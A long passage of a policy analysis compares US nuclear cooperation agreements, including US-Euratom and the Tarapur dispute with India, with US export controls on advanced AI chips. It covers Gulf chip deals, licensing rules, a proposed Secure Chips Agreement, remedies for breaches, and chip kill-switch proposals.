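The European Commission also considered it unacceptable that a future change in American law might alter the terms of a signed agreement, and it obtained an article to prevent this despite strong American resistance. An arbitral tribunal would decide how long certain consent rights should last if the agreement ended and the two sides disagreed. The United States also gave up, in practice, a claim that would have extended its obligations to more material of non-American origin.

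Each side described the agreement to suit its audience. Clinton (1995), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the EURATOM-United States Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement*, promised that it would "substantially upgrade U.S. controls" and set a high standard for others. The Commission told European governments that the consent was "de facto irrevocable". Both descriptions were partly right. The United States gained firmer guarantees of peaceful use, security and safeguards, some of which would outlast the agreement, but Europe had never much objected to those. On reprocessing, the main point of dispute, the United States gained almost no usable control. Greenberg thinks the agreement gave up even the "last fig leaf" of retained consent rights.

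Clinton also stated a commercial motive, which was to show that the United States was a reliable supplier and to keep its nuclear exports to Europe growing. Those goals made it hard for the United States to threaten to stop selling.

According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the agreement runs for thirty years and can then continue in five-year periods. Its first term ended in April 2026, and Kerr and Nikitin still counted it as in force that September.

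### When Russia offers a reactor

Europe had its own enrichment and reprocessing companies. A country without them can still avoid American terms by buying from another supplier. For reactors, the main alternative is Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. It has taken on projects in Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh, and the Russian government often lends most of the money. Russia agreed to lend Egypt up to $25 billion for its first nuclear plant. Rosatom is also pursuing much smaller markets. The American Nuclear Society's *Sizewell B gets 20-year life extension; SMR agreements signed around the world* reports a road map for a small Russian reactor in Rwanda.

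Competition from other reactor suppliers gives American officials a reason to relax their demands. The United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that leaves enrichment open, and the Energy Department's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* presented it as part of restoring America's "competitive edge". If the United States had insisted that Saudi Arabia renounce enrichment completely, Saudi Arabia could have bought its reactors from Russia, China or perhaps South Korea.

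Buyers also care about things other than loose terms. Slovakia agreed in January 2026 to work with the United States on a large new reactor, partly to move away from Russian designs, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). As a Euratom member, Slovakia was already covered by the generous terms of the 1996 US-Euratom agreement, so the American offer came with few new restrictions.

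The Nuclear Suppliers Group also limits how far competition can lower nuclear standards. Its members, which include Russia and China, have agreed to require IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, with a few exceptions. Russia sometimes takes back its spent fuel, which keeps the plutonium from the host more reliably than an American consent right would. No similar suppliers' group covers AI chips, and China has no reason to join one meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

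### An "intergovernmental" agreement between two companies

The first prominent attempt at a chip bargain came in April 2024, when Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the Emirati government. A detailed "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern security and compliance. The US and Emirati governments had helped shape the agreement, but despite its name, the parties were Microsoft and G42.

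*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, gives some of the terms of Microsoft's deal with G42. G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese firms train AI models on it. Each company would give security assurances to its own government. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. This would allow Microsoft to seize G42's assets in many countries without going through Emirati courts.

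G42 also agreed to comply with American regulations as they changed, a commitment Europe had spent years negotiating to avoid. G42 was in a weaker position because it wanted chips and investment that only American companies could provide. A company can also accept such a term more easily than a government that has to defend it in public.

The arrangement depends heavily on Microsoft, which holds shares in G42 and a seat on its board, and would damage its own investment by imposing a large penalty. The detailed safeguards were also secret. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a full briefing.

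The more basic weakness of a company's promise is that it doesn't bind the owner's other companies. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, which helped clear the way for its deal with Microsoft. But according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, control of those stakes passed to another investment vehicle under the Emirati national security adviser, who also controls G42. A promise by the UAE itself could have covered both companies.

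The arrangement did bring chips to the Emirates. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there under licenses from the Biden administration. In September the Trump administration had licensed much newer GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Each GB300 is several times as powerful as an A100, so the actual number of new chips is much smaller. Microsoft now describes the assurance agreement as a framework "between two private companies".

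### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was more systematic. According to Reuters reporter Freifeld, its three tiers let close allies buy unlimited chips, let most of the world buy limited numbers, and barred countries of concern such as China from buying any.

The top tier consisted of 18 allies. Each country in the middle tier had a basic cap through 2027 of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 49,900 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count against the cap, and companies that met strict security standards could apply for much larger allowances of their own.

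The Biden administration also offered to double the cap for governments that signed an arrangement to align their export controls and technology security with those of the United States. This was quite close to the nuclear bargain, because a government would have received more chips in return for its promises. Unlike a 123 agreement, the arrangement was optional, since a country could keep the basic allowance without signing.

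Many governments objected to being in the middle tier at all. Ten EU members were in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, were not. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division also clashed with the EU's single market, in which a company can normally move servers from Germany to Poland as freely as within Germany. Europe had dealt with the same problem in the nuclear negotiations, when the United States had separate agreements with five European countries, including Portugal and Austria, and the Commission made it a political priority to replace them with the common agreement.

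Countries such as Switzerland, Israel and Singapore were in the middle tier despite close relations with the United States. The United States assigned the tiers itself, and these countries learned theirs when it published the rule, whereas a nuclear buyer negotiates its terms.

The caps never took practical effect, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American partners had been protesting. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, and that the Commerce Department should have submitted its decision not to enforce it to Congress. BIS did not remove most of the rule until November 2026. A government that had planned its data centers around a cap, or signed an arrangement to raise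 it, would have gained little from doing so.

### The Gulf approvals of 2025

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. During the President's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the Emirates secured a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Lawfare reports that 20 percent would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the Emirates. G42 would also lead construction of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

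The first approvals for the Gulf companies themselves came six months later and were much smaller. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, values 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion. It reports that Humain had announced plans that same day to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so Humain's approval covered about 6 percent of the chips it planned to buy.

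The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs about 500,000 chips, so G42's 35,000 would fill 1.4 percent of the planned campus. But at roughly 60,000 TPP per chip, they total about 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for the entire country through 2027.

The approvals require both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish with its announcement. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish them so that other buyers and American suppliers would know what to prepare for. Unless the requirements are public, outsiders can't tell whether G42 has to ask before taking on a large tenant, whether American officials can visit, or what would happen after a breach.

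AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* describes a U.S.-Saudi memorandum on AI and a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership" that the two countries' top diplomats signed a day later. According to the official account, the partnership covers the supply of advanced chips, but the public descriptions contain no list of Saudi duties like the nine conditions in a 123 agreement. AGSI also asks whether the governments had privately agreed on a longer delivery schedule, or whether the United States was approving small numbers of chips to keep its leverage.

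The Gulf states pay for access partly with money. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) linked the approval to Emirati investment in American data centers, energy and chip factories. Such investment may make the Emirates more reluctant to fall out with Washington, but it doesn't restrict what anyone does with the chips. In the nuclear bargain, the host instead gains access by making promises about the material itself.

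Lawfare proposes that the United States ask for more, such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies or the replacement of some Chinese cloud services that Gulf governments use. An Emirati government platform, for example, runs on Tencent's cloud. These demands would cover activities that involve no American chips, much as a 123 agreement requires IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, whatever its origin. The Emirates accepted an even broader restriction in 2009 when they gave up enrichment and reprocessing. But Lawfare concedes that a full break with Chinese AI is unrealistic.

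### The draft that would have involved governments

In early 2026, American officials considered turning these arrangements into a general rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on March 6 that draft regulations would require American permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators to any country.

The requirements grew with the size of the order. TrendForce, a market research firm, citing Reuters, reported that even shipments of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. To get an exemption, the chipmaker would have to monitor the chips after export, and the buyer would have to run software that stopped them from being linked into large clusters. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips might need its government to give assurances to the American government. American officials could inspect installations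 approaching 200,000 chips on site. Freifeld adds that for 200,000 chips or more, officials considered requiring the foreign country to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

As written, the draft was closer to a 123 agreement than anything BIS had tried before. Large orders would have required promises from the host government, and the largest would have come with inspections. But the United States requires a nuclear agreement even for a single reactor's fuel, whereas the draft did not involve the governments of small buyers. Its investment condition also has no counterpart among the nine nuclear conditions. That condition would have let a rich country use investment to get chips that an equally trustworthy poor country couldn't.

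The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, a week after those reports. Officials said it had only been preliminary, and a former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. Three days later the department opened a new phase of a program to promote exports of complete American AI packages. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes tighter chip review and the push to spread American technology and security standards as parts of one strategy. In November, BIS issued a major rule that extended license requirements and controlled remote access without asking host governments to promise anything.

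### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a multilateral treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that fell short of the safeguards set by an international AI agency. The model is Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards. A state that lost access to the chips could import them again once it met the agency's safeguards.

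Belfield would build this in four phases. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. They would then establish a chain of custody, which would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and check it with random audits. In the third phase, they would require security features in the hardware. They would withhold chips from states that had not joined only in the last phase.

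A host state would accept such terms partly out of self-interest. Chips go out of date within years, so a state can't stockpile enough to ignore the suppliers for long. In Europe in 1995, by contrast, most of the nuclear material in dispute was already there and would stay useful for decades. Belfield also argues that states with strict AI rules would not want to compete with "compute havens" that had none, and that only a few countries would have to cooperate because they make nearly all the essential parts.

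Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, divide states into haves and have-nots, and antagonize China. He replies that existing export controls already create these problems, while a treaty would at least give excluded states a way to gain access. The argument is persuasive for a country such as Saudi Arabia, which would know what it had to do to buy chips. It is less persuasive for China, which would have to accept safeguards designed largely by its rivals in return for chips they might still find reasons to withhold.

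The agreement would include the government promise that a chip license lacks, but it would not create a consent right. A member in good standing could import chips and rent them to anyone the common standards allowed. If the United States wanted the right to approve a particular tenant in Malaysia, it would still need a separate agreement with Malaysia, just as it needs Section 123 agreements alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

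BIS already considers assurances from the host government when it approves a data center in advance, and a bilateral agreement could extend those assurances to the whole country. The host might keep a national register of advanced chips, require operators to report large tenants, and admit inspectors. In return, the United States could license chips for years at a time and accept written limits on when it could cut off the supply. CSET similarly recommends that the United States add formal governance and oversight to its Gulf deals and bring them under a common framework.

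### Whether access is worth the terms

Some opposition to the March draft was about sovereignty. Capacity's *Washington* (2026), a telecoms trade press article, warned that American control over chip sales could stall AI projects worldwide and threaten countries' control over their own digital affairs. A host state has more to lose from consent rights over chips than from those over nuclear material. Most countries with reactors don't plan to reprocess fuel, so an American veto over reprocessing rarely affects them, but data centers take on customers all the time.

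The strongest reason to sign is that refusing doesn't free the host from American control. A Malaysian operator that wants advanced American chips already has to follow BIS's rules, which Malaysia didn't help write and BIS can change overnight. An agreement would at least let Malaysia negotiate the terms and perhaps get protection against sudden changes. This reason holds only while Malaysia can't get good enough chips elsewhere.

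For now the United States has a large advantage. Lawfare judged in 2025 that only the United States could provide high-end chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limited how many chips China could make and how good they were. But CSET warns that the time for striking good bargains may be running out. It cites early 2025 research by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which found that Huawei's Ascend 910C was about 60 percent as fast as an H100 at running models. That may be enough for a government that wants a chatbot for its tax office, but it would be a much greater handicap for a company trying to train a leading model.

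Chinese companies can also sell cloud computing instead of chips. CSET notes that Alibaba has been expanding its AI cloud services in Malaysia and the Philippines, so a customer there may not need to buy any hardware. The United States has tried to make the Chinese alternative less attractive. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules because they were probably made with American technology. A host government that already resents American control over chips from the United States is unlikely to welcome its extension to Chinese chips.

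Host states would weigh these terms differently. The Gulf states want huge clusters quickly, have the money and can't get enough equivalent chips from China, so they would probably accept fairly intrusive terms for a dependable supply. Malaysia has more reason to hesitate, because its data centers could lose Chinese customers. The EU would be very unlikely to accept an agreement that treated its members differently, and judging by the Euratom talks, it would ask for advance consent, protection from new American laws and strict limits on suspension. The United States could get an agreement by offering all that, but its consent right over European data centers might then be about as hard to use as its consent right over European plutonium.

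## What the origin state can do when terms are broken

If Japan reprocessed American fuel without permission, the United States couldn't undo the separation of the plutonium, but it could stop selling Japan nuclear goods. In the most serious cases, it could also demand the return of what it had supplied. It would expect inspections to continue whatever happened to the agreement. The best test of these remedies is a long dispute with India over two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, in which the United States stopped supplying fuel and then tried to keep control of the fuel it had already sent.

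### Three nuclear remedies

The most usable penalty is ending supply. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the President must stop nuclear exports to a country after determining that it has materially violated its cooperation agreement. Unauthorized reprocessing would presumably count. A state without nuclear weapons also loses its supply if the President determines that it has exploded a nuclear device, materially violated its safeguards agreement, or worked on weapons without making enough progress toward stopping.

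The cutoff takes effect only after the President makes the determination. Even then, the President can waive it by finding that it would seriously harm American nonproliferation goals or otherwise endanger national security. Congress has 60 days of continuous session to pass a joint resolution against the waiver, but the President could veto that resolution.

The right to demand return of the material is narrower. Under the US Code's *International Activities*, it arises only if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. Reprocessing without consent does not trigger it unless a particular agreement provides for that.

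There appears to be no public record of the United States formally using this right against an unwilling government. It has taken back a lot of highly enriched uranium from foreign research reactors, but with the hosts' cooperation. Taiwan may be the closest case. When American officials learned in 1988 that it was again working toward a weapon, they pressed it to shut down a Canadian-supplied research reactor and give up the spent fuel. Taiwan's dependence on the United States for its defense probably mattered more than any clause in an agreement.

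The third remedy is to continue safeguards even after the agreement ends or the IAEA stops inspecting. This requires less of the buyer than returning a reactor, because the buyer only has to keep doing what it already does. But the country still has to let inspectors in, and North Korea expelled them in 2002.

### The 1963 agreement

The United States and India signed their agreement on the Tarapur nuclear power plant in August 1963. The text is in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). General Electric supplied two reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts, and the US government lent India $80 million to build the plant. The United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the plant needed for thirty years, and India promised to run it only on that uranium.

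This gave the United States a lot of leverage at first. The agreement allowed sales of up to 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, and the fuel on the initial list of deliveries contained about 1,865 kilograms, so roughly 87 percent of the supply was still to come.

India could reprocess the spent fuel in its own plants "upon a joint determination of the Parties" that safeguards could be effectively applied there. The Carter administration later used nearly the same clause to delay Japan's Tokai plant by declining to join the determination.

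If India broke its guarantees and didn't correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and require the return of the equipment and fuel. That went further than the right of return Congress later wrote into law.

Two other passages caused trouble later. India put on record that it accepted safeguards on the reactors only because they would run solely on American fuel. If the fuel stopped, India could argue that it no longer had a reason to accept safeguards. The agreement was also to last thirty years, and it did not specify whether any duties would continue after that.

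### India's test and the American cutoff

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur. But CIRUS used American heavy water. India had promised to use the water only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful.

According to *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (Milhollin, 1987), the State Department said nobody could establish the plutonium's origin conclusively because India had mixed the American heavy water with its own. Yet the department admitted that American water must have been in the reactor when it made the plutonium. The United States imposed no penalty for a breach. Milhollin, a law professor who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, was arguing the American side, which makes his criticism of the State Department more telling.

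The United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a direct result of India's nuclear test, according to *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2009). It also got India to promise in 1974 that Tarapur's plutonium would be used only for Tarapur's needs, and it kept sending fuel.

Congress caused the break with a 1978 law that barred further fuel exports, after a grace period, to any state without nuclear weapons that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities. India refused, but this did not violate the Tarapur agreement, because the 1963 text required inspection only of Tarapur and the material connected with it. India could therefore say that the United States was breaking its promise.

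President Carter tried to avoid a complete break, and in June 1980 he authorized more uranium for Tarapur. Blocking the shipments required both chambers of Congress. The House voted 298 to 98 to block them, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them, according to a New York Times report in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. A week later, India's foreign minister told Secretary of State Muskie that India needed the second shipment at once. Earlier delays had left Tarapur running below full capacity, Muskie (1980) reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*.

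So the cutoff hurt before it was complete, but Washington also worried that the Soviet Union would step in as supplier. By late 1979 American officials had found an alternative in France, which *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a historian's conference abstract, calls the "non-US, non-Soviet option".

France took over the fuel supply in 1982 and made its first delivery in May 1983. It did so under the 1963 agreement, so the safeguards, the promise of peaceful use and the American role in approving reprocessing remained. Milhollin argued that the United States was still cooperating with India through a delegate, and that this probably broke its own 1978 law.

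### Who controlled the spent fuel

By 1987 Tarapur's spent fuel contained about 1,300 kilograms of plutonium, enough for roughly 160 bombs by the IAEA's figure for the amount needed to make one. American officials maintained that they still controlled the fuel. Indian officials disagreed and gave three reasons.

One of India's arguments was that the IAEA had already settled the question. The IAEA had taken over inspections at Tarapur from the United States in 1971, and in 1980 it agreed to apply safeguards at PREFRE, an Indian reprocessing plant that was handling fuel from other reactors. India concluded that no further American determination was necessary. The text of the 1971 agreement favors the American side, because it suspended the United States' safeguards rights while the IAEA was inspecting but left the other rights between the two governments unchanged.

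Milhollin added that safeguards at PREFRE were ineffective anyway. Even a 1 percent measurement error would hide 13 of the 1,300 kilograms, and a press report had put the plant's error at about 10 percent, which would hide 130 kilograms.

India also argued that the end of American supply released it from its duties. Business India (1993) wrote that India could have lifted safeguards from the spent fuel and reprocessed it in 1983 if the United States did not want to complete the contract. This argument was stronger than American officials liked to admit, given what India had put on record in 1963. It was weaker after 1983, because India had accepted French fuel on the old terms.

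The third argument was that all duties under the agreement would end when it expired in October 1993. Milhollin replied that this would make the agreement "an option contract for weapons". Fuel that France shipped in 1987 would come out of the reactor in 1992 and cool for a year, after which India could do as it liked with the plutonium. It is hard to believe that the United States intended that. But the drafters did not say which duties would survive, though they could have done so in a sentence.

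Milhollin wanted the United States to demand assurances from India while there were still fuel deliveries to stop, and to tell France to stop them if India refused. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief for the American side, also argued for acting early, because by 1993 there would be no deliveries left to suspend. The United States could also call in the unpaid $45.8 million of its loan. If India didn't pay, it would be in default on another $2.4 billion of American aid loans. But India was by then repaying more each year than it received in new loans, so it could have retaliated by stopping its payments.

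Milhollin thought the right to take the fuel back was nearly useless because there were too few shipping casks, the railroad to Bombay had limited capacity, and the work would take many years. Nobody could take back a whole reactor, or the training the United States had given more than one thousand Indian scientists.

The United States never forced a confrontation. When the agreement ran out, India agreed with the IAEA to keep the plutonium under safeguards rather than declare it free for military use. They did this first through letters exchanged in October and December 1993 and then through the IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994). That August the two sides discussed extending the agreement to fuel from another supplier, according to a letter published by the IAEA (1994).

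The United States was less able to keep its right over reprocessing. Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) reported that the United States had finally conceded India's right to reprocess the Tarapur fuel, but it inferred this from the IAEA's clearance of an Indian plan to use plutonium-bearing fuel. Still, after the expiry, no agreement in force allowed the United States to withhold a joint determination.

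### What was left after supply stopped

The American consent right lasted about a decade after American supply ended, mainly because the United States arranged for France to deliver fuel on American terms. If the United States had simply stopped supply in 1980, India would have had an idle power station, a pool of spent fuel containing plutonium, and a respectable argument that it had no remaining obligations. To preserve the consent right, the United States gave up the option of punishing India by leaving it without fuel.

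Any country likely to sell India fuel belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or followed similar rules, so India couldn't avoid safeguards by changing suppliers. This seems to explain why India kept safeguards in 1993, when it needed a new source of fuel, better than obedience to the American reading of the 1963 text does.

Even so, the right protected only one stock of material. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 without needing Tarapur's plutonium, because it had other reactors that no supplier controlled.

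The cutoff also damaged the United States' reputation as a supplier. When India negotiated its next agreement, it obtained American support for a strategic fuel reserve in case supplies were interrupted again. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), an Indian commentary, still cited Tarapur as a reason to worry about the American right to suspend reprocessing consent.

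### Licenses, fines and blacklists

The chip remedies apply first to companies. If a Malaysian data center operator took on a large Chinese tenant without permission, BIS could deny its future license applications or revoke an existing license. BIS could also fine the operator up to twice the value of the transaction, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges if the violation was willful. A fine works best against a company with assets in the United States. In 2023 the American hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei without a license.

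A heavier penalty is placement on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign companies and organizations that need a license to receive some or all goods under American export controls. BIS usually refuses these licenses. It can also ban a company from receiving any such goods. It did this in April 2018 to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine.

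ZTE stopped so quickly because it needed a constant flow of American components. A data center that has already installed its chips can keep renting them out after BIS lists it, so the listing mostly limits its expansion.

BIS could also try to restrict the use of chips already installed. American export law forbids anyone to use, finance or service an item knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China. It told bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). That wording allows BIS to change its position later. If it did, repair firms, lenders and Nvidia would have good reason to stop doing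 business with the operator.

### Punishing the host country

The November 2026 rule on remote access adds penalties for whole countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider a range of consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips going there
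- a lower status in the American export control system, which can mean fewer exemptions from licensing
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

New license requirements would be the easiest to impose. After consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five that now need a license because of the risk of diversion. Restricting imports would be a larger step and would presumably need a different law, since the main export control statute doesn't give BIS power over imports. Import restrictions could badly hurt a country such as Malaysia, which sells the United States large quantities of electronics.

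Unlike a nuclear buyer, Malaysia has not promised to police its companies, so the United States would be punishing it for not enforcing American law. The penalty would also fall on operators that had followed the rules. This might lead them to lobby for stricter enforcement, or it might just anger everyone.

The United States is more likely to carry out these threats against some countries than others. It has not yet carried out any, and the rule commits the Commerce Department only to "consider" them. Four Presidents in turn spared Euratom a nuclear cutoff because it would have done too much damage, and a dispute with Japan over data centers could easily end the same way.

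### How long a cutoff takes to hurt

A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two. Its owner can stretch the remaining fuel by running at lower power, as India did at Tarapur, but it eventually runs out. A plant may operate for sixty years, so the supplier has dozens of chances to review the buyer's behavior.

An AI chip needs only electricity and cooling, and it wears out slowly. The best public failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. During 54 days in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from the chips' memory. Those 220 failures amount to 1.3 percent of the chips, or about 9 percent a year. If every failure were permanent, a data center with 10,000 H100s and no replacements would have about 7,500 left after three years and 6,200 after five. Technicians can fix many faults, so the losses would be smaller.

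Companies' accounts suggest a similar useful life. In 2025 Amazon began writing off some of its servers over five years instead of six, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta moved to five and a half. These are estimates of how long the equipment will be worth running, and it may work for longer.

Obsolescence would hurt a cut-off operator sooner than wear would. By the American measure of processing power, Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip is almost nine times as powerful as the H100 from 2022. About 1,130 Rubins could therefore match the 10,000 H100s while using less space and much less electricity. The operator could still run existing models for customers, but it would struggle to compete for customers who wanted to train a leading one.

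Withholding spare parts and software would speed this up, though perhaps not by much. Nvidia's drivers keep working after a ban, and an operator without updates mainly loses security fixes and support for new kinds of models. Buyers in China also get banned chips repaired unofficially. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies there specialized in repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month.

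The supplier's leverage is therefore weakest in the first year or two after delivery, when the operator has new hardware and doesn't need more. It grows as the chips age and the operator starts planning to replace them. That is too late for a supplier worried about a particular training run, which may be over in weeks.

The short useful life of chips also helps the supplier, because its right over the hardware needs to survive a breach for only a few years. A ten-year-old accelerator is hardly worth controlling. Plutonium-239, by comparison, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so Tarapur's spent fuel will outlast the governments disputing it. However, any model trained on the chips during those few years can last indefinitely.

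### Chips that need permission to run

The United States could in principle require that exported chips stop working without its approval. This would give a chip supplier a remedy that no uranium supplier has. The United States can't, for example, remotely shut down a reactor in Japan.

The usual proposal is offline licensing. The chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, checks for a signed digital license that allows the chip to run for a limited time or amount of work. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the operator installs another. The researcher James Petrie published a minimal design in 2024 and argued that existing chips could support it within about a year through a firmware update. The chips would need to reject unsigned firmware, block the reinstallation of older versions, and store the license data securely. Public documents suggested that the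 H100 could do all three. Someone with the right equipment could still attack a chip physically, but would have to repeat the attack reliably on thousands of chips.

Under offline licensing, a chip would need license renewals to keep working, much as a reactor needs refueling. After a breach, the origin state could decline to renew the license instead of having to find a new penalty. Operators planning a breach would be unlikely to install a licensing update voluntarily, so the supplier would have to build the licensing in before export.

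Choosing the length of the license would be difficult. If licenses lasted 90 days and the supplier learned of a breach at a random moment, the chips would keep running for another 45 days on average. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 B200s could finish seven training runs of 10^26 operations. Weekly licenses would cut the average to three and a half days, but a dispute or technical failure that stopped renewals for a week would shut down every compliant data center that used the chips.

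In May 2025 Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, said he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Nvidia rejected the whole idea in an August statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in shutdown control would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project to encrypt phone calls while keeping official access to them, and the security flaws researchers found in it.

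This objection is strongest against a command that can switch off a chip at any moment. With expiring licenses, someone who stole the signing key could keep forbidden chips running but couldn't use the key to turn off anyone else's. An attack on the office that issues the licenses, or a mistake in the firmware, could still do great damage. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since few customers want a machine that a foreign government can stop.

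China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip shows how a buyer might react to a kill switch. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American experts as saying that remote shutdown technology for the company's chips was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia's sales of it fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. American licensing restrictions and China's wish to support its own chipmakers explain much of the fall, and how much the fear of a kill switch contributed is unknown. But that fear gave Chinese officials a respectable reason to turn buyers away, and a real kill switch would give other governments the same reason to consider rival chips.

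### Stopping a service

The United States has much stronger remedies when foreigners use an American company's service than when they buy its chips. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare described the episode that October in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". It concluded that the government now had a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models.

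Anthropic's customers used the models over a network and never held the weights. The government therefore had to deal with only one company, under its own jurisdiction, and didn't need to find any hardware or ask a host state for help. If the models had been running from copies in Malaysian data centers, the order would have reached Anthropic and perhaps some of the operators, but nobody could have been sure that every copy had stopped running.

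In a middle case, an American company owns and runs the data center abroad. Microsoft can close a customer's account in Abu Dhabi from its headquarters, even if the customer objects to American law. In July 2025 it suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The host state's courts still mattered, but Nayara had already lost access when it went to them.

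This is one reason for the United States to treat American operators more leniently than foreign ones, as it does in the five countries that now need licenses, and a reason for host states to want their own chips. The customers who lost Anthropic's models for nineteen days hadn't broken any terms, and they could only wait or switch to another model.
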